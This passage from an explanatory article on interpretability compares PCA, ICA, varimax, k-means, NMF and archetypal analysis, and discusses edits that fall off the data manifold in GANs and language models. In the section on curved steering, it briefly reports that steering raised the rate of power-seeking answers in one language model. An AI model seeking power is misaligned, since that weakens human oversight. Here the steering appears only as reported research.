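In the example, an error of 0.1 gives a bound of 2 × 0.1/0.1 = 2 for the first component. Since no sine exceeds 1, this bound allows any rotation. For the plane, the bound is 2 × 1.41 × 0.1/3.9, or about 0.07, which limits the tilt to roughly 4 degrees. A researcher can therefore trust the plane but has no grounds for naming its axes.

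These are worst-case limits, and the actual rotation may be much smaller. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (Tran and Vu, 2025) derives bounds for smaller gaps by accounting for how the noise interacts with the eigenvectors. Still, near-ties may partly explain why Fel and colleagues found PCA's directions unstable across samples, since they compared the directions one by one.

### Do rotated components help?

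If the subspace is good but its axes are arbitrary, we can keep the subspace and look for better axes inside it. The most popular way to do this is varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958. It takes the PCA scores, scaled so that every component has the same variance, and rotates the axes to maximize the sum of the scores' fourth powers. A rotation doesn't change the sum of the squares, so the sum of the fourth powers is largest when each input has a few large scores and many small ones. The rotation also leaves the reconstructions unchanged.

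Statisticians objected for decades that a rotation that doesn't affect the fit can't reveal anything real. Anderson and Rubin showed in 1956 that this is true if the underlying factors are Gaussian. Rohe and Zeng reply that the Gaussian is the exception, because by Maxwell's theorem it is the only distribution of independent variables that looks the same after every rotation. With other distributions, the shape of the data contains information about the right axes. In 300,000 New York Times articles, for example, plots of the principal components showed streaks at an angle to the axes, and varimax aligned the axes with them.

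Varimax requires factors that are independent and have a kurtosis above 3. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a variable's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. It is 3 for a Gaussian variable and higher for one with heavier tails. Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable that equals zero more than five-sixths of the time has a kurtosis above 3, so a concept absent from that share of inputs meets the kurtosis condition. A concept present at constant strength in half of the inputs doesn't meet it, because its kurtosis is only 1. According to *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022), the sample size known to be sufficient grows without limit as the kurtosis falls towards 3.

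Independent component analysis (ICA), a closely related method, also scales the principal component scores to equal variance, then searches for the rotation that makes them as non-Gaussian as possible. Undoing the scaling gives directions in activation space that need not be perpendicular. ICA could therefore recover the wolf and husky directions if their strengths are independent and non-Gaussian. *σ-PCA* (2023) explains that components with equal variance can't be separated by variance, nor Gaussian ones by independence. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) notes that ICA is still guaranteed to separate the components when one of them is Gaussian, but not when two are.

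*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) provides good evidence that ICA finds better axes than PCA in language models. Liu and Han fitted ICA to a million activations per layer in three small models, GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They compared it with PCA by sparse probing, which means training a classifier on only the few components that best separate one category of text from the others, then measuring its accuracy. ICA consistently beat PCA. Since the two methods can span the same space, this suggests that the choice of axes matters a good deal when one keeps only a few.

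Liu and Han also drew 150 ICA components at random and had experts label them. The experts were highly confident about 127 of the labels, which included "gaming language" and "follow, violate rules". A second expert tested each of the 127 on new prompts, some that should activate the component and some that should not, and judged 121 labels supported and 6 partially supported. The audit covered only ICA components, however, so it doesn't show how many PCA components people could label.

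ICA is harder to run than PCA. With the standard stopping rule and unscaled activations, it converged in only 2 of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small. Liu and Han raised this to 10 by scaling every activation to length one and accepting a fit once 95% of the components had converged. ICA's assumption of independence is also doubtful, since dogs' ears and snouts tend to appear together.

Rotation doesn't solve superposition either, because a rotated basis has no more directions than the original one. In the 120-degree example, every rotation is equally good by the varimax criterion, because the average fourth power of the scores is 0.375 along every direction in the plane. ICA can use other measures of non-Gaussianity, some of which would favour particular axes, but it would still return two directions for three concepts.

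### When a component does match a concept

PCA can recover concepts exactly under the right conditions. Suppose each activation is the mean plus a few concept directions, each multiplied by its strength:

a = μ + z₁c₁ + z₂c₂ + …

If the directions are perpendicular unit vectors and the strengths are uncorrelated, the covariance matrix is

Var(z₁)c₁c₁ᵀ + Var(z₂)c₂c₂ᵀ + …

The eigenvectors of this matrix are the concept directions. If the variances also differ clearly, PCA returns each concept as a separate component, and the Davis–Kahan theorem bounds how far sampling error can move the estimated directions from the true ones.

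A whole layer's activations on varied inputs are unlikely to meet these conditions, but researchers can get much closer by designing inputs that differ mainly in one factor. Representation engineering does this with contrasting pairs for a concept that has an opposite, such as honesty.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied concepts with many values. They wrote template sentences with one slot, filled the slot with different days, colours, ages or temperatures, and ran PCA on the activations from layer 19 of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Values with similar meanings lay close together in the leading components. The days of the week formed a cycle, and the colours formed a curved, bowl-like surface, with hue varying around a circle and lightness varying along another dimension.

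To check whether the model uses these arrangements, Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved activations from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. The probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. This is good evidence that the shapes matter to the model's output, but it isn't evidence about any single component, because the researchers moved activations between averages and not along the axes PCA returned.

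The days of the week probably don't correspond to a single component. If they are represented by seven points spaced evenly around a circle, their variance is equal in every direction within the circle's plane, as with the three concepts at 120 degrees. PCA would then recover the plane, but the two axes within it would be arbitrary. One sample might give an axis through Monday, and another an axis through Tuesday. An ordered quantity such as temperature is more likely to correspond to a single component, as long as its values lie close to a straight line.

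## Why can one global subspace put reconstructions off the data manifold?

Even when PCA finds the right plane for the days of the week, most of that plane is empty. The seven days lie around a ring, and their mean is in the middle, where there is no day. The same can happen when activations are spread along a curve or gathered in separate clumps. The global subspace is flat and unbounded, so a reconstruction can land where the network never produces activations.

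### Impossible signs

In the earlier three-point example, the first component covered 98% of the variance. Keeping only that component gives these reconstructions:

- (0, 1) becomes (−0.04, 0.85)
- (2, 0) becomes (2.08, 0.31)
- (4, 0) becomes (3.96, −0.17)

Two of the three reconstructions contain a negative number, which a ReLU layer cannot output. These numbers are small, but they may produce effects in later layers that no real input would. For example, a neuron in the next layer might compute ReLU(−a₂), where a₂ is the second entry of the activation. Since a₂ is never negative for a real input, this neuron always outputs zero during training. The weights applied to its output therefore make no difference to any training example and can have almost any value. For the third reconstruction, the neuron outputs 0.17, so those weights affect the layers that follow.

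The reconstruction error does not show whether the layer could have produced a given reconstruction. The middle point has the largest error, 0.32, about twice that of each of the other two, yet its reconstruction is the only one the layer could have produced.

A simple repair is to replace the negative entries with zeros, which always moves the reconstruction closer to the original activation. But the result usually lies outside the global subspace, so it is no longer the exact sum of the mean and the components. Negative entries are not a problem in the residual stream, which researchers often work with in language models. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output, and its entries can have either sign.

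### Curvature and gaps

Suppose the activations lie on an ellipse centred on the origin that extends 2 units from the centre along its long axis and 1 unit along its short axis. The points are (2 cos t, sin t), with the angle t spread evenly. The variance is 2 along the long axis and 0.5 along the short one, so the first component explains 80% of the total. Keeping only that component sets every point's second coordinate to zero.

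The point (0, 1) then becomes (0, 0), the empty centre of the ellipse, 1 unit from the nearest activation. The point (0, −1) also becomes (0, 0), so g receives the same numbers for two inputs on opposite sides of the ellipse. Only (2, 0) and (−2, 0) stay on the ellipse. Covering more of the variance wouldn't necessarily help. If the ellipse were 10 units from centre to end instead of 2, the first component would cover 99% of the variance, but (0, 1) would still land in the centre, 1 unit from the nearest activation.

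Separate clusters cause similar trouble. Suppose the activations for wheels, windows and dogs' ears form three tight clusters of equal size at (−3, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 2). Their mean is (0, 0.67). The first component runs horizontally and covers 87% of the variance. It separates wheels from windows, but the ears score zero on it, so their reconstruction is the mean, in the gap between the other two clusters. A second component would restore all three clusters. In general, the centres of m clusters can need up to m − 1 components, so a layer that separates hundreds of kinds of objects may need hundreds of components.

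### The error bound

For activations that nobody has edited, there is a limit to how far off the manifold a reconstruction can be. Let D be the set of activations the network produces for real inputs. The original activation a belongs to D, so the nearest point of D can't be further from the reconstruction â than a is:

dist(â, D) ≤ ‖â − a‖

The right-hand side is the reconstruction error for that input. For the ellipse with one component, both sides equal 1 at the point (0, 1). The point (1, 0.87) is reconstructed as (1, 0), which is 0.82 from the ellipse, and the reconstruction error is 0.87.

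Increasing the number of components k never increases the reconstruction error for any input, and keeping all p components reduces it to zero. A researcher who only reconstructs activations and checks the predictions can therefore treat the off-manifold problem as part of this error and reduce it by keeping more components. This probably helps explain why PCA reproduced predictions more faithfully than NMF in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, even though PCA reconstructions can contain impossible values.

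The bound limits only the distance. As with any reconstruction error, a small one can still change the prediction.

### Editing the coefficients

The bound depends on the scores being those of a real activation. Researchers who want to know what a component does usually change its score. In ablation, they remove the component. In steering, they add a multiple of it to push the output in some direction. If the edit moves the reconstruction by a distance δ, the bound becomes

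dist(edited â, D) ≤ ‖â − a‖ + δ

A larger k shrinks only the first term.

Two components rebuild every point on the ellipse exactly, but editing the scores can still move a point off it. The point (2, 0) has scores 2 and 0. Setting the first score to zero gives (0, 0), the empty centre again. Adding 2 to the first score instead gives (4, 0), 2 units beyond the end of the ellipse. Keeping edits inside the convex hull would rule out (4, 0) but still allow the centre.

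Reconstructions can leave the data manifold because PCA makes the scores uncorrelated, which is weaker than making them independent. On the ellipse, the two scores are uncorrelated, but when the first is 0, the second has to be 1 or −1. Changing one score without the other therefore usually produces a combination that never occurs in the data.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved that taking some coordinates from one real activation and the rest from another can produce a point off the manifold, unless the manifold is a box with sides parallel to the axes. For example, if the activations fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin, combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Their coordinates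 are single neurons, but PCA scores are also coordinates, measured along rotated axes. Swapping scores between inputs therefore always stays on the manifold only if the scores fill a box, so that every combination of individually possible values can occur.

### What happens to importance scores

An importance score based on ablation compares g at two points, and the second may be a point where training never constrained g. To see how much this can matter, take two networks whose activations lie on the ellipse. The rest of the first network always outputs 1:

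g₁(a) = 1

The rest of the second computes

g₂(a) = a₁²/4 + a₂²

which also equals 1 everywhere on the ellipse. The two networks agree on every real input, so no test set could tell them apart. But if we delete the first component from (2, 0), the output of g₁ stays at 1 while that of g₂ drops to 0. The component's importance is 0 in one network and 1 in the other, entirely because of what they compute at the centre.

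Gradient-based scores have the same weakness, even though they don't require a large edit. At (2, 0), the gradient of g₂ is (1, 0), so multiplying it by the score of 2 gives an importance of 2. The same calculation for g₁ gives 0. The ellipse runs vertically there, so the gradient of g₂ points straight off it and describes a change that doesn't occur in real inputs.

The difficulty largely disappears if g is linear, because the outputs for real inputs then determine g throughout the space those inputs span, including at the centre. This is another advantage of using the last feature map of an image classifier, as Zhang and colleagues did. But g is far from linear in earlier layers and in most layers of a language model.

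An ablation shows what g outputs at the edited point, but people usually run ablations to learn how the network handles real inputs, which requires a further inference. Grant and colleagues similarly argue that whether an off-manifold edit does harm depends on the claim it is meant to support. An edit that moves the activation only along directions that g ignores is harmless to claims about the output. It can still be misleading about an intermediate layer, where the change may be visible before later layers cancel it.

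### GANSpace and global directions

Image generators gave researchers an early way to see the effects of such edits, because any damage is visible in the picture. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator that turns random numbers into images and a second network that tries to tell those images from photographs. In the StyleGAN2 generator, an eight-layer mapping network f turns a random vector z into a latent vector w with 512 entries, and the remaining layers draw the image from w. The data manifold is then the set of vectors f can output, and researchers can sample it as densely as they like.

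In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) computed w for many random vectors and ran PCA on the results. To edit an image, they added a multiple of a component to its w and redrew the image. The method is global because it uses the same components for every image.

In all the generators examined, only the first 20 or so components made large changes to viewpoint and layout, while the later ones changed appearance and detail. In one test on cats, fixing the first 8 scores and randomising the other 504 kept the pose and camera angle roughly the same but changed the cat's appearance and the background. Fixing the last 504 and randomising the first 8 changed the pose and kept the appearance the same. Eight randomly chosen directions did not separate pose from appearance in this way.

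Härkönen and colleagues also reported that the scores in StyleGAN2 are nearly independent. This is close to the favourable case above, because when scores are independent, every combination of their individual values can occur. This near-independence may explain why moderate edits with global directions usually gave convincing pictures.

The directions did not affect every image in the same way, though. An edit that added wrinkles to adult faces barely changed a child's face. Some components also changed several attributes at once. The second component for faces changed both head rotation and apparent gender, although applying it to only the first three layers that receive w gave a purer rotation. Making a car sportier tended to put it on an open road, probably because marketing photographs show sports cars that way. In *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*,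 Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) also found that GANSpace's edits were of high quality but could be highly entangled, and that replacing PCA with ICA improved them. Entanglement is a separate problem from leaving the manifold, because an edit can change several things at once and still produce a realistic picture.

### Local Basis

*Do Not Escape From the Manifold* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) argues that global directions fail because the latent space is curved. Its alternative, Local Basis, computes new directions for each image.

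It uses the Jacobian J of the mapping network at z, which is the matrix that turns a small change in z into the resulting change in w. The SVD of J gives pairs of unit vectors, uᵢ in the space of random vectors and vᵢ in the latent space, with

Juᵢ = σᵢvᵢ

A small step along uᵢ therefore moves w along vᵢ by about σᵢ times the step's length. The vectors vᵢ, in descending order of σᵢ, form the Local Basis at w.

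Choi and colleagues prove that this is the same as running PCA on a small cloud of points around w. Add a little Gaussian noise cε to z, where c is small and the entries of ε are independent with variance 1. To a first approximation, the latent vector becomes

w′ = w + cJε

The covariance matrix of these points is c²JJᵀ. Its eigenvectors, the principal components of the cloud, are also the left singular vectors vᵢ of J. The method therefore gives the result of a local PCA without collecting any samples. On an ordinary graphics card, it took about 0.05 seconds per picture.

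The proof also shows why a short edit stays on the manifold. The mapping network is made of linear pieces, and within one piece

w + tvᵢ = f(z + (t/σᵢ)uᵢ)

The edited vector is therefore an output of f. A longer edit crosses into other pieces, where the equation no longer holds. For these edits, Choi and colleagues use a method they call Iterative Curve-Traversal. It splits the path into short steps, recomputes the basis after each one, and follows the new direction that best matches the previous one.

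They compared these methods with GANSpace and with SeFa, another global method, which takes its directions from the network's weights. Using a StyleGAN2 trained on faces, they moved latent vectors along the first or second direction of each method by distances of up to 12. At each distance, they measured the quality of 10,000 edited images with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs; lower is better. The global methods also had fairly low scores for small edits, but for larger ones their scores rose sharply and the faces became badly distorted. Local Basis kept much lower scores for these larger edits, both with and without the curved path.

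GANSpace's faces were fairly stable when the score along only one direction changed, but deteriorated when the scores along two directions changed at once. This fits the argument about boxes, since two scores that are each possible may not be possible together.

Choi and colleagues inferred that the faces deteriorated because the edits had left the manifold. That is plausible, given how Local Basis works, but the FID scores alone don't prove it, because FID measures how realistic the images are, not how far w is from the manifold.

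To test whether the latent space is curved, they compared the subspaces spanned by the leading local directions at different points. These subspaces were much more alike at two nearby points than at two random points, so the best directions change from place to place. Even so, subspaces at random points were more alike than arbitrary subspaces would be. GANSpace's global subspace was closer to the local subspaces than local subspaces at two random points were to each other, so it captures a limited shared orientation.

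### Measuring local dimension

*Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation*, a 2022 follow-up by Choi, Hwang and colleagues, estimates how many of the 512 local directions matter at each point. Most of the Jacobian's singular values are tiny. In the latent space of StyleGAN2, the 150th is about 0.5% of the first. The researchers use a series of statistical tests to find the values that are too large to be noise, and take the number of those values as the local dimension. The estimate is 44 at one point they illustrate. The estimates depend on a threshold for discarding very small values before the tests, but changing it did not change the ordering of the layers.

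Choi and colleagues also tested directly whether an edit leaves the manifold. They moved w a distance of 2 along one local direction, then searched for the z whose output f(z) came closest to the edited vector. If the edit had stayed on the manifold, the search should have found a z that reproduced it. The remaining distance grew steadily from the leading directions to the later ones, so even local directions lead off the manifold after the first few dozen. This is better evidence than image quality, although the search might sometimes miss the best z. They ran the test on local directions, so it doesn't measure how far GANSpace's edits stray from the manifold.

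The paper's main result involves a measure called Distortion, which is the average angle between the local subspaces at random points divided by the average for nearby points. A flat manifold would have low Distortion because its local subspaces would be much the same everywhere. The researchers measured how much worse the FID was with GANSpace's first direction than with the first Local Basis direction in different layers of the mapping network. The correlation between this gap and Distortion was 0.98, 0.81 and 0.70 in three generators. Each figure is based on at most eight layers, so the exact values aren't very reliable, but all three support the idea that global PCA does worse where the manifold is more curved.

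Global directions also did well in layer 7, where moving along GANSpace's first two components caused no visible damage. This layer had the lowest Distortion of the three compared in pictures. The same edits left artefacts in layer 3, the most distorted layer, and in layer 8, the one people normally use. Whether one global subspace is good enough therefore depends on the layer and the size of the edit.

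### Off-manifold edits in newer work

More recent studies have examined edits in language models, where there is no picture to inspect and no mapping network to define the manifold. Researchers have to compare the edited activations with a sample of natural ones. (For image classifiers, Fel and colleagues used scores that detect out-of-distribution inputs.)

Grant and colleagues made this comparison for three methods. The first adds the difference between the average activations of two groups. The second replaces an activation with its reconstruction from an SAE. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a rotation of the activation space and then swaps a few of the rotated coordinates between inputs. For each method, they measured the Earth Mover's Distance between natural and edited activations, which is the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other. This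 distance was always larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. They used PCA only to plot the results and didn't test edits along principal components, but there is little reason to expect those edits to stay closer to the natural activations.

They also constructed a small network to show how an off-manifold edit can give a misleading answer. The activations have four entries, and each of two classes has two possible activations:

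- class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

Three ReLU neurons take the activation as input, and the network outputs "A" if the sum of their outputs is above zero. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now outputs "A". Only the third neuron is active after this edit, and it is never active for the four natural activations. The edit produced the expected output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use, so it isn't a good test of what makes something an A.

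Such an edit can also have effects that show up only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, a signal from elsewhere can favour a third class, C. A signal of 0.8 makes the network answer "C" for the edited activation but not for any natural one. A researcher who tested the edit without that signal would see nothing wrong.

Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the edited activation onto the convex hull of class A, or onto a PCA subspace fitted to that class alone. In their example, both projections give (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The third neuron no longer activates, and the network no longer outputs "A". They take this as confirmation that the edit worked only because it was off the manifold.

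Their example also shows a weakness of the repair. The projected point is the average of the two A activations, but the network doesn't classify it as A. It is another empty centre, inside the hull and the PCA subspace but not among the activations the network produces. The projection also cancels the edit to the other B activation, even though that edit had turned it into an A through a neuron that real A's use. So if an effect disappears after projection, either the original edit or the projection may be at fault.

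Some evidence suggests that keeping edited activations closer to natural ones helps in practice. Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS for edited activations that differ from natural ones with the same properties. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced this difference without making the swaps less accurate. In a small synthetic task, they trained DAS on one group of classes and tested it on another. The distance between edited and natural activations during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes, with larger distances associated with lower accuracy.

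### Curved steering

If straight edits leave a curved manifold, curved edits might work better. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this with kernel PCA, which maps the activations into a larger space containing products of their entries before applying PCA. A straight line in that space generally corresponds to a curve in the original one. The method moves the activation from one class average towards another in the larger space, then maps it back approximately. The baseline is ordinary steering along the difference between the two class averages, so the experiment tests a global straight direction but not a principal component specifically.

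The first experiments used artificial data on parts of a sphere in a 512-dimensional space. Straight and curved steering performed about equally on gently curved data. On strongly curved data, straight steering pushed points far off the surface, while curved steering pushed them about a third as far.

The results for language models were less clear. In Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, curved steering raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight steering. In Phi-3.5 Mini Instruct, it raised the probability of answers that accept human correction by 93 points, compared with 2. But straight steering did much better at making Llama's answers humorous or rude. Across the 16 comparisons in the paper's main table, curved steering did better in 10, did worse in 5 and tied in 1, although according to the paper's summary it consistently outperforms straight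 steering.

These scores measure how strongly the model's behaviour changed. They don't show whether the edited activations stayed near the manifold, so they are only indirect evidence that leaving it caused the weaker results.

Raval and colleagues try to measure curvature separately. They train autoencoders on the activations and divide the length of the shortest path along the learned surface by the straight-line distance. They take a ratio well above 1 as evidence against a flat geometry. But in the formula they give, the straight-line distance is between the autoencoder's compressed codes, so an autoencoder that mapped a perfectly flat surface to closely spaced codes would also produce a high ratio. The ratio therefore isn't a clean measure of curvature, though the differences they found between concepts are interesting.

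### PCA as a container for the manifold

Some recent work still treats a global subspace as a good approximation to the relevant region. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a method that reduces a language model's activations to 64 principal components, then fits a curved surface inside that subspace. To steer from one value of a concept to another, the method follows the surface in 50 steps. PCA only has to find a subspace large enough to contain the manifold, and a second model finds the manifold within it.

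The method also keeps the part of the activation that PCA leaves out. If u is the original code and u′ the edited one, the new activation is

a′ = a + V(u′ − u)

Without an edit, this returns the original activation exactly. The bound therefore no longer includes the reconstruction error, and a′ can't be further from the manifold than the length of the edit. *Curveball Steering* adds back the leftover part for the same reason.

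However, the curved and straight steering methods differ in more than their paths. The curved method edits only the 64 components, while the straight one replaces the entire activation with a point on the line between two averages. If the curved method does better, either its path or the information it preserves about the prompt could explain the improvement.

*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026), by contrast, argues against keeping the leftover part, because it comes from the original prompt and may not suit the new value of the concept. The paper calls the PCA subspace a "shadow" of the full space. Its baselines, both straight and curved, use the same kind of 64-component edit, but its own method replaces all 4,096 entries of the activation.

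The ellipse shows that either keeping or dropping the leftover part can be right, depending on how much we change the score. If we keep one component and start from (0, 1), the score is 0 and the leftover part is (0, 1). Raising the score to 0.2 gives (0.2, 1) if we keep the leftover part, which is about 0.005 from the ellipse, and (0.2, 0) if we drop it, which is 0.99 away. Raising the score to 2 instead gives (2, 1) if we keep the leftover part, which is 0.56 from the ellipse, and (2, 0) if we drop it, which is on the ellipse.

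## How does PCA compare with clustering, non-negative and convex decompositions?

PCA allows any score on any component, so its reconstructions can lie anywhere in a flat space, most of which contains no data. Clustering with k-means restricts reconstructions to a few points, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to a cone, and archetypal analysis to a convex hull. These restrictions usually reduce accuracy, which is worthwhile only if the smaller region matches the data manifold better or if people find the concepts easier to recognise.

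### k-means

K-means starts with k points in activation space and assigns each activation to the nearest one. It then moves each point to the average of the activations assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The total squared distance between activations and their assigned centres never rises, but the final centres depend on the starting points, so people usually run k-means several times and keep the best result.

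In k-means, a concept is a group of inputs with similar activations, and its vector is the group's average. Each activation is reconstructed as one of these k averages. Fel and colleagues point out that this makes k-means inexpressive, because each activation gets exactly one concept. For example, a patch that shows a dog's ear against grass has to count as either ear or grass.

k-means works well when activations form tight clumps. With three centres, it would reproduce the wheels, windows and dogs' ears of the earlier example almost exactly, whereas PCA with one component put the ears in an empty gap. Fel and colleagues go further and argue that reconstructing with centroids keeps every result within the observed distribution. That doesn't hold for curved clusters. On the ellipse from the previous section, which extends 2 units from its centre one way and 1 unit the other, k-means with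 two clusters separates the left half from the right. The centres are at (−1.27, 0) and (1.27, 0), each 0.68 from the nearest activation. Using more clusters would bring the centres closer to the curve.

### NMF

A common way to fit NMF is to alternate between finding the best non-negative codes for a fixed dictionary and finding the best non-negative dictionary for fixed codes. Each step is easy to solve exactly, but different starting points can lead to different dictionaries.

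Because the codes are non-negative, NMF can only add its dictionary vectors. One concept can't cancel what another contributes, whereas the principal components did cancel each other in the wolf and husky example. NMF's concepts therefore tend to correspond to parts of things, while PCA's components describe the input as a whole.

NMF's reconstructions lie in a cone that starts at the origin and contains every non-negative mixture of the dictionary vectors. Suppose a layer with two neurons produces the activations (2, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 2). A dictionary of (2, 1) and (1, 2) reproduces all three, since (1, 1) is one third of their sum. A new activation at (3, 1) lies outside the cone because reproducing it exactly would require a coefficient of −1/3 on the second vector. NMF sets that coefficient to zero and returns the nearest point in the cone, (2.8, 1.4).

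This example also shows a weakness of NMF. The dictionary (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is just the two neurons, reproduces the same activations equally well. *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis* (Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues, 2025) explains that the NMF cone can be wider than the data require, so the dictionary vectors lie away from the data and are harder to interpret. One remedy is to add a penalty that keeps the cone narrow.

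The cone also has no outer limit, so it includes the point (200, 100), although no activation in the example is close to it. NMF therefore rules out negative values, which a ReLU layer can't produce, but not values far too large.

NMF also computes the code for a new activation differently from PCA. A PCA score is a dot product, so it changes linearly with the activation, whereas an NMF coefficient can stay at zero over a range of activations and then start to rise. k-means codes are non-linear too, because they jump when an activation crosses from one cluster to another. Fel and colleagues suspect that this non-linearity is essential for good concept extraction, but they don't test this.

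### Variants of NMF

Semi-NMF keeps the codes non-negative but allows negative entries in the dictionary, so it suits layers whose activations have both signs, such as the residual stream of a language model. The cone formed by the dictionary vectors can point anywhere, and it fills the whole space if their directions are varied enough.

Convex NMF instead requires each dictionary vector to be a weighted average of real activations. In the two-neuron example, this excludes (1, 0) and (0, 1), because neither lies within the triangle of the three activations. The only two-vector dictionary that reconstructs the activations exactly is then (2, 1) and (1, 2). The codes can still be arbitrarily large, so the reconstructions again fill a cone. Archetypal analysis also requires the coefficients in each code to sum to one, which keeps the reconstructions bounded.

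| Method | Dictionary vectors | Code | What a concept is | Where reconstructions lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Perpendicular, length one | Any numbers | An axis of variation with two ends | A flat space through the mean |
| k-means | Averages of groups | A single 1, otherwise zeros | A group of similar inputs | One of k points |
| NMF | Non-negative | Non-negative | A part that combines with others | A cone without negative values |
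| Semi-NMF | Any | Non-negative | A direction that the code can only add | A cone that can point anywhere |
| Convex NMF | Weighted averages of activations | Non-negative | A blend of real inputs, in any amount | A cone through the data |
| Archetypal analysis | Weighted averages of activations | Non-negative, sums to one | An extreme example | The convex hull of the archetypes |

### Archetypal analysis

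Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman introduced archetypal analysis in 1994. According to Alcacer and colleagues, the idea came from computer models of ozone in the lower atmosphere, which often took 24 hours to simulate one day. Researchers could simulate only a few days, so they needed to choose days that represented the rest.

The method approximates each activation as a weighted average of k archetypes:

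a ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₖvₖ, with every uᵢ ≥ 0 and u₁ + … + uₖ = 1

Each archetype vⱼ is itself a weighted average of the activations in the sample. Fitting the model alternates between two steps. The first holds the archetypes fixed and finds the point in their convex hull nearest to each activation. The second holds the codes fixed and adjusts the weights that define each archetype to reduce the total squared error. As with NMF, this procedure can get stuck in a suboptimal solution.

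A single archetype is best placed at the mean of the data. With more than one, there is always an optimal solution in which the archetypes lie on the boundary of the data's convex hull. This makes them extreme examples, unlike k-means centres, which are typical ones. Alcacer and colleagues illustrate this with images of handwritten nines. The three archetypes were a narrow upright nine, a narrow slanted one and a wide upright one, and the method described every other nine as a mixture of these. They also mention a study that applied archetypal analysis to a hidden layer of an image classifier to find artistic styles.

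Archetypal analysis leaves less freedom than PCA to rotate the dictionary, because archetypes must stay inside the data's convex hull and a rotation usually moves some of them outside it. Alcacer and colleagues give conditions under which the archetypes are unique up to their order. Each archetype must draw on at least one activation that no other archetype uses, and at least one activation must have a code consisting of that archetype alone. Subtracting the mean from the data matters a lot in PCA, but it doesn't change the codes in archetypal analysis.

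This helps in the example of three concepts at 120 degrees, where each input contained exactly one concept and PCA's axes were arbitrary. Archetypal analysis with three archetypes returns the three concepts, because a smaller triangle would leave an error and a larger one isn't allowed. k-means with three centres also finds them. But if inputs can contain two of the concepts at once, some activations are sums such as c₁ + c₂, which lie outside the triangle, and neither method can fit all the data with three vectors.

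Archetypal codes also give shares rather than amounts, because their weights must sum to one. With archetypes at (2, 1) and (1, 2), the activation (1, 1) is reconstructed as (1.5, 1.5), since an exact reconstruction would need weights that sum to only two-thirds. To represent a weak version of a concept, the method needs another archetype near zero. Outliers are a further problem, since a single unusual activation may lie on the edge of the hull and pull an archetype towards it.

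When all three use the same data, PCA with k − 1 components has a squared error no larger than that of k-means with k centres or archetypal analysis with k archetypes. This follows from PCA's error guarantee, because any k points lie in a flat space of at most k − 1 dimensions.

### A convex hull is not a manifold

Alcacer and colleagues list as a merit of archetypal analysis that its representations stay within the feasible data domain. Because these representations are weighted averages of activations, they do stay within any limits that can be written as linear inequalities. For example, if no activation has a negative entry, no weighted average has one, and if two neurons never sum to more than 10, they don't in any weighted average either. But if the activations lie on a curved manifold or one with gaps, a weighted average can fall outside it.

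For example, suppose the archetypes are at the four ends of the ellipse's axes, (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their convex hull is a diamond inside the ellipse. For the activation (1.41, 0.71), the nearest point in the diamond is (1.25, 0.38), a mixture of 62% of (2, 0) and 38% of (0, 1). This reconstruction is 0.37 from the original activation, and no other point on the ellipse is closer to the reconstruction. PCA with two components reproduces the activation exactly.

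Adding archetypes along the curve reduces the error, and placing one at every activation in the sample would eliminate it. Edits could still produce points in the empty centre. For example, shifting half the weight of the activation (2, 0) to the opposite archetype gives (0, 0). Combining half of (0, 1) with half of (0, −1) gives the same point, so the centre's code isn't unique. Alcacer and colleagues warn that this can happen whenever the number of archetypes exceeds the number of dimensions by more than one.

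One adaptation of the method, archetypoid analysis, requires each dictionary vector to be a data point, so each vector lies on the manifold, but mixtures of them may not. Another, kernel archetypal analysis, finds the archetypes in a transformed space, much as kernel PCA does with components. These archetypes generally have no exact counterpart in the original activation space, so one can't inspect them there. Alcacer and colleagues recommend such extensions only when the standard assumptions fail, such as when the data is strongly curved.

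### A direct comparison on three image classifiers

Fel and colleagues compared PCA, k-means and NMF on three image classifiers: EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2. They used features from the penultimate layer and fitted each method separately to each of ten ImageNet classes, with 16,000 images per class. They appear to have used 20 concepts, because 95% of the coefficients in the k-means codes were zero, as expected if each code has a single 1 among 20 entries.

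They used five measures:

- Relative error: the size of the reconstruction error relative to the activations.
- Sparsity: the share of zeros in the codes. (The text defines it as the share of non-zero entries, but the published numbers fit the opposite definition.)
- Stability: how much the concept vectors change between subsets of 1,000 images. An algorithm pairs up the vectors from different subsets to make the total match as good as possible, and the researchers then compare each pair by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.
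- "FID": the 1-Wasserstein distance between the original activations and their reconstructions. This is another name for the Earth Mover's Distance. It is not the Fréchet Inception Distance, despite the shared abbreviation.
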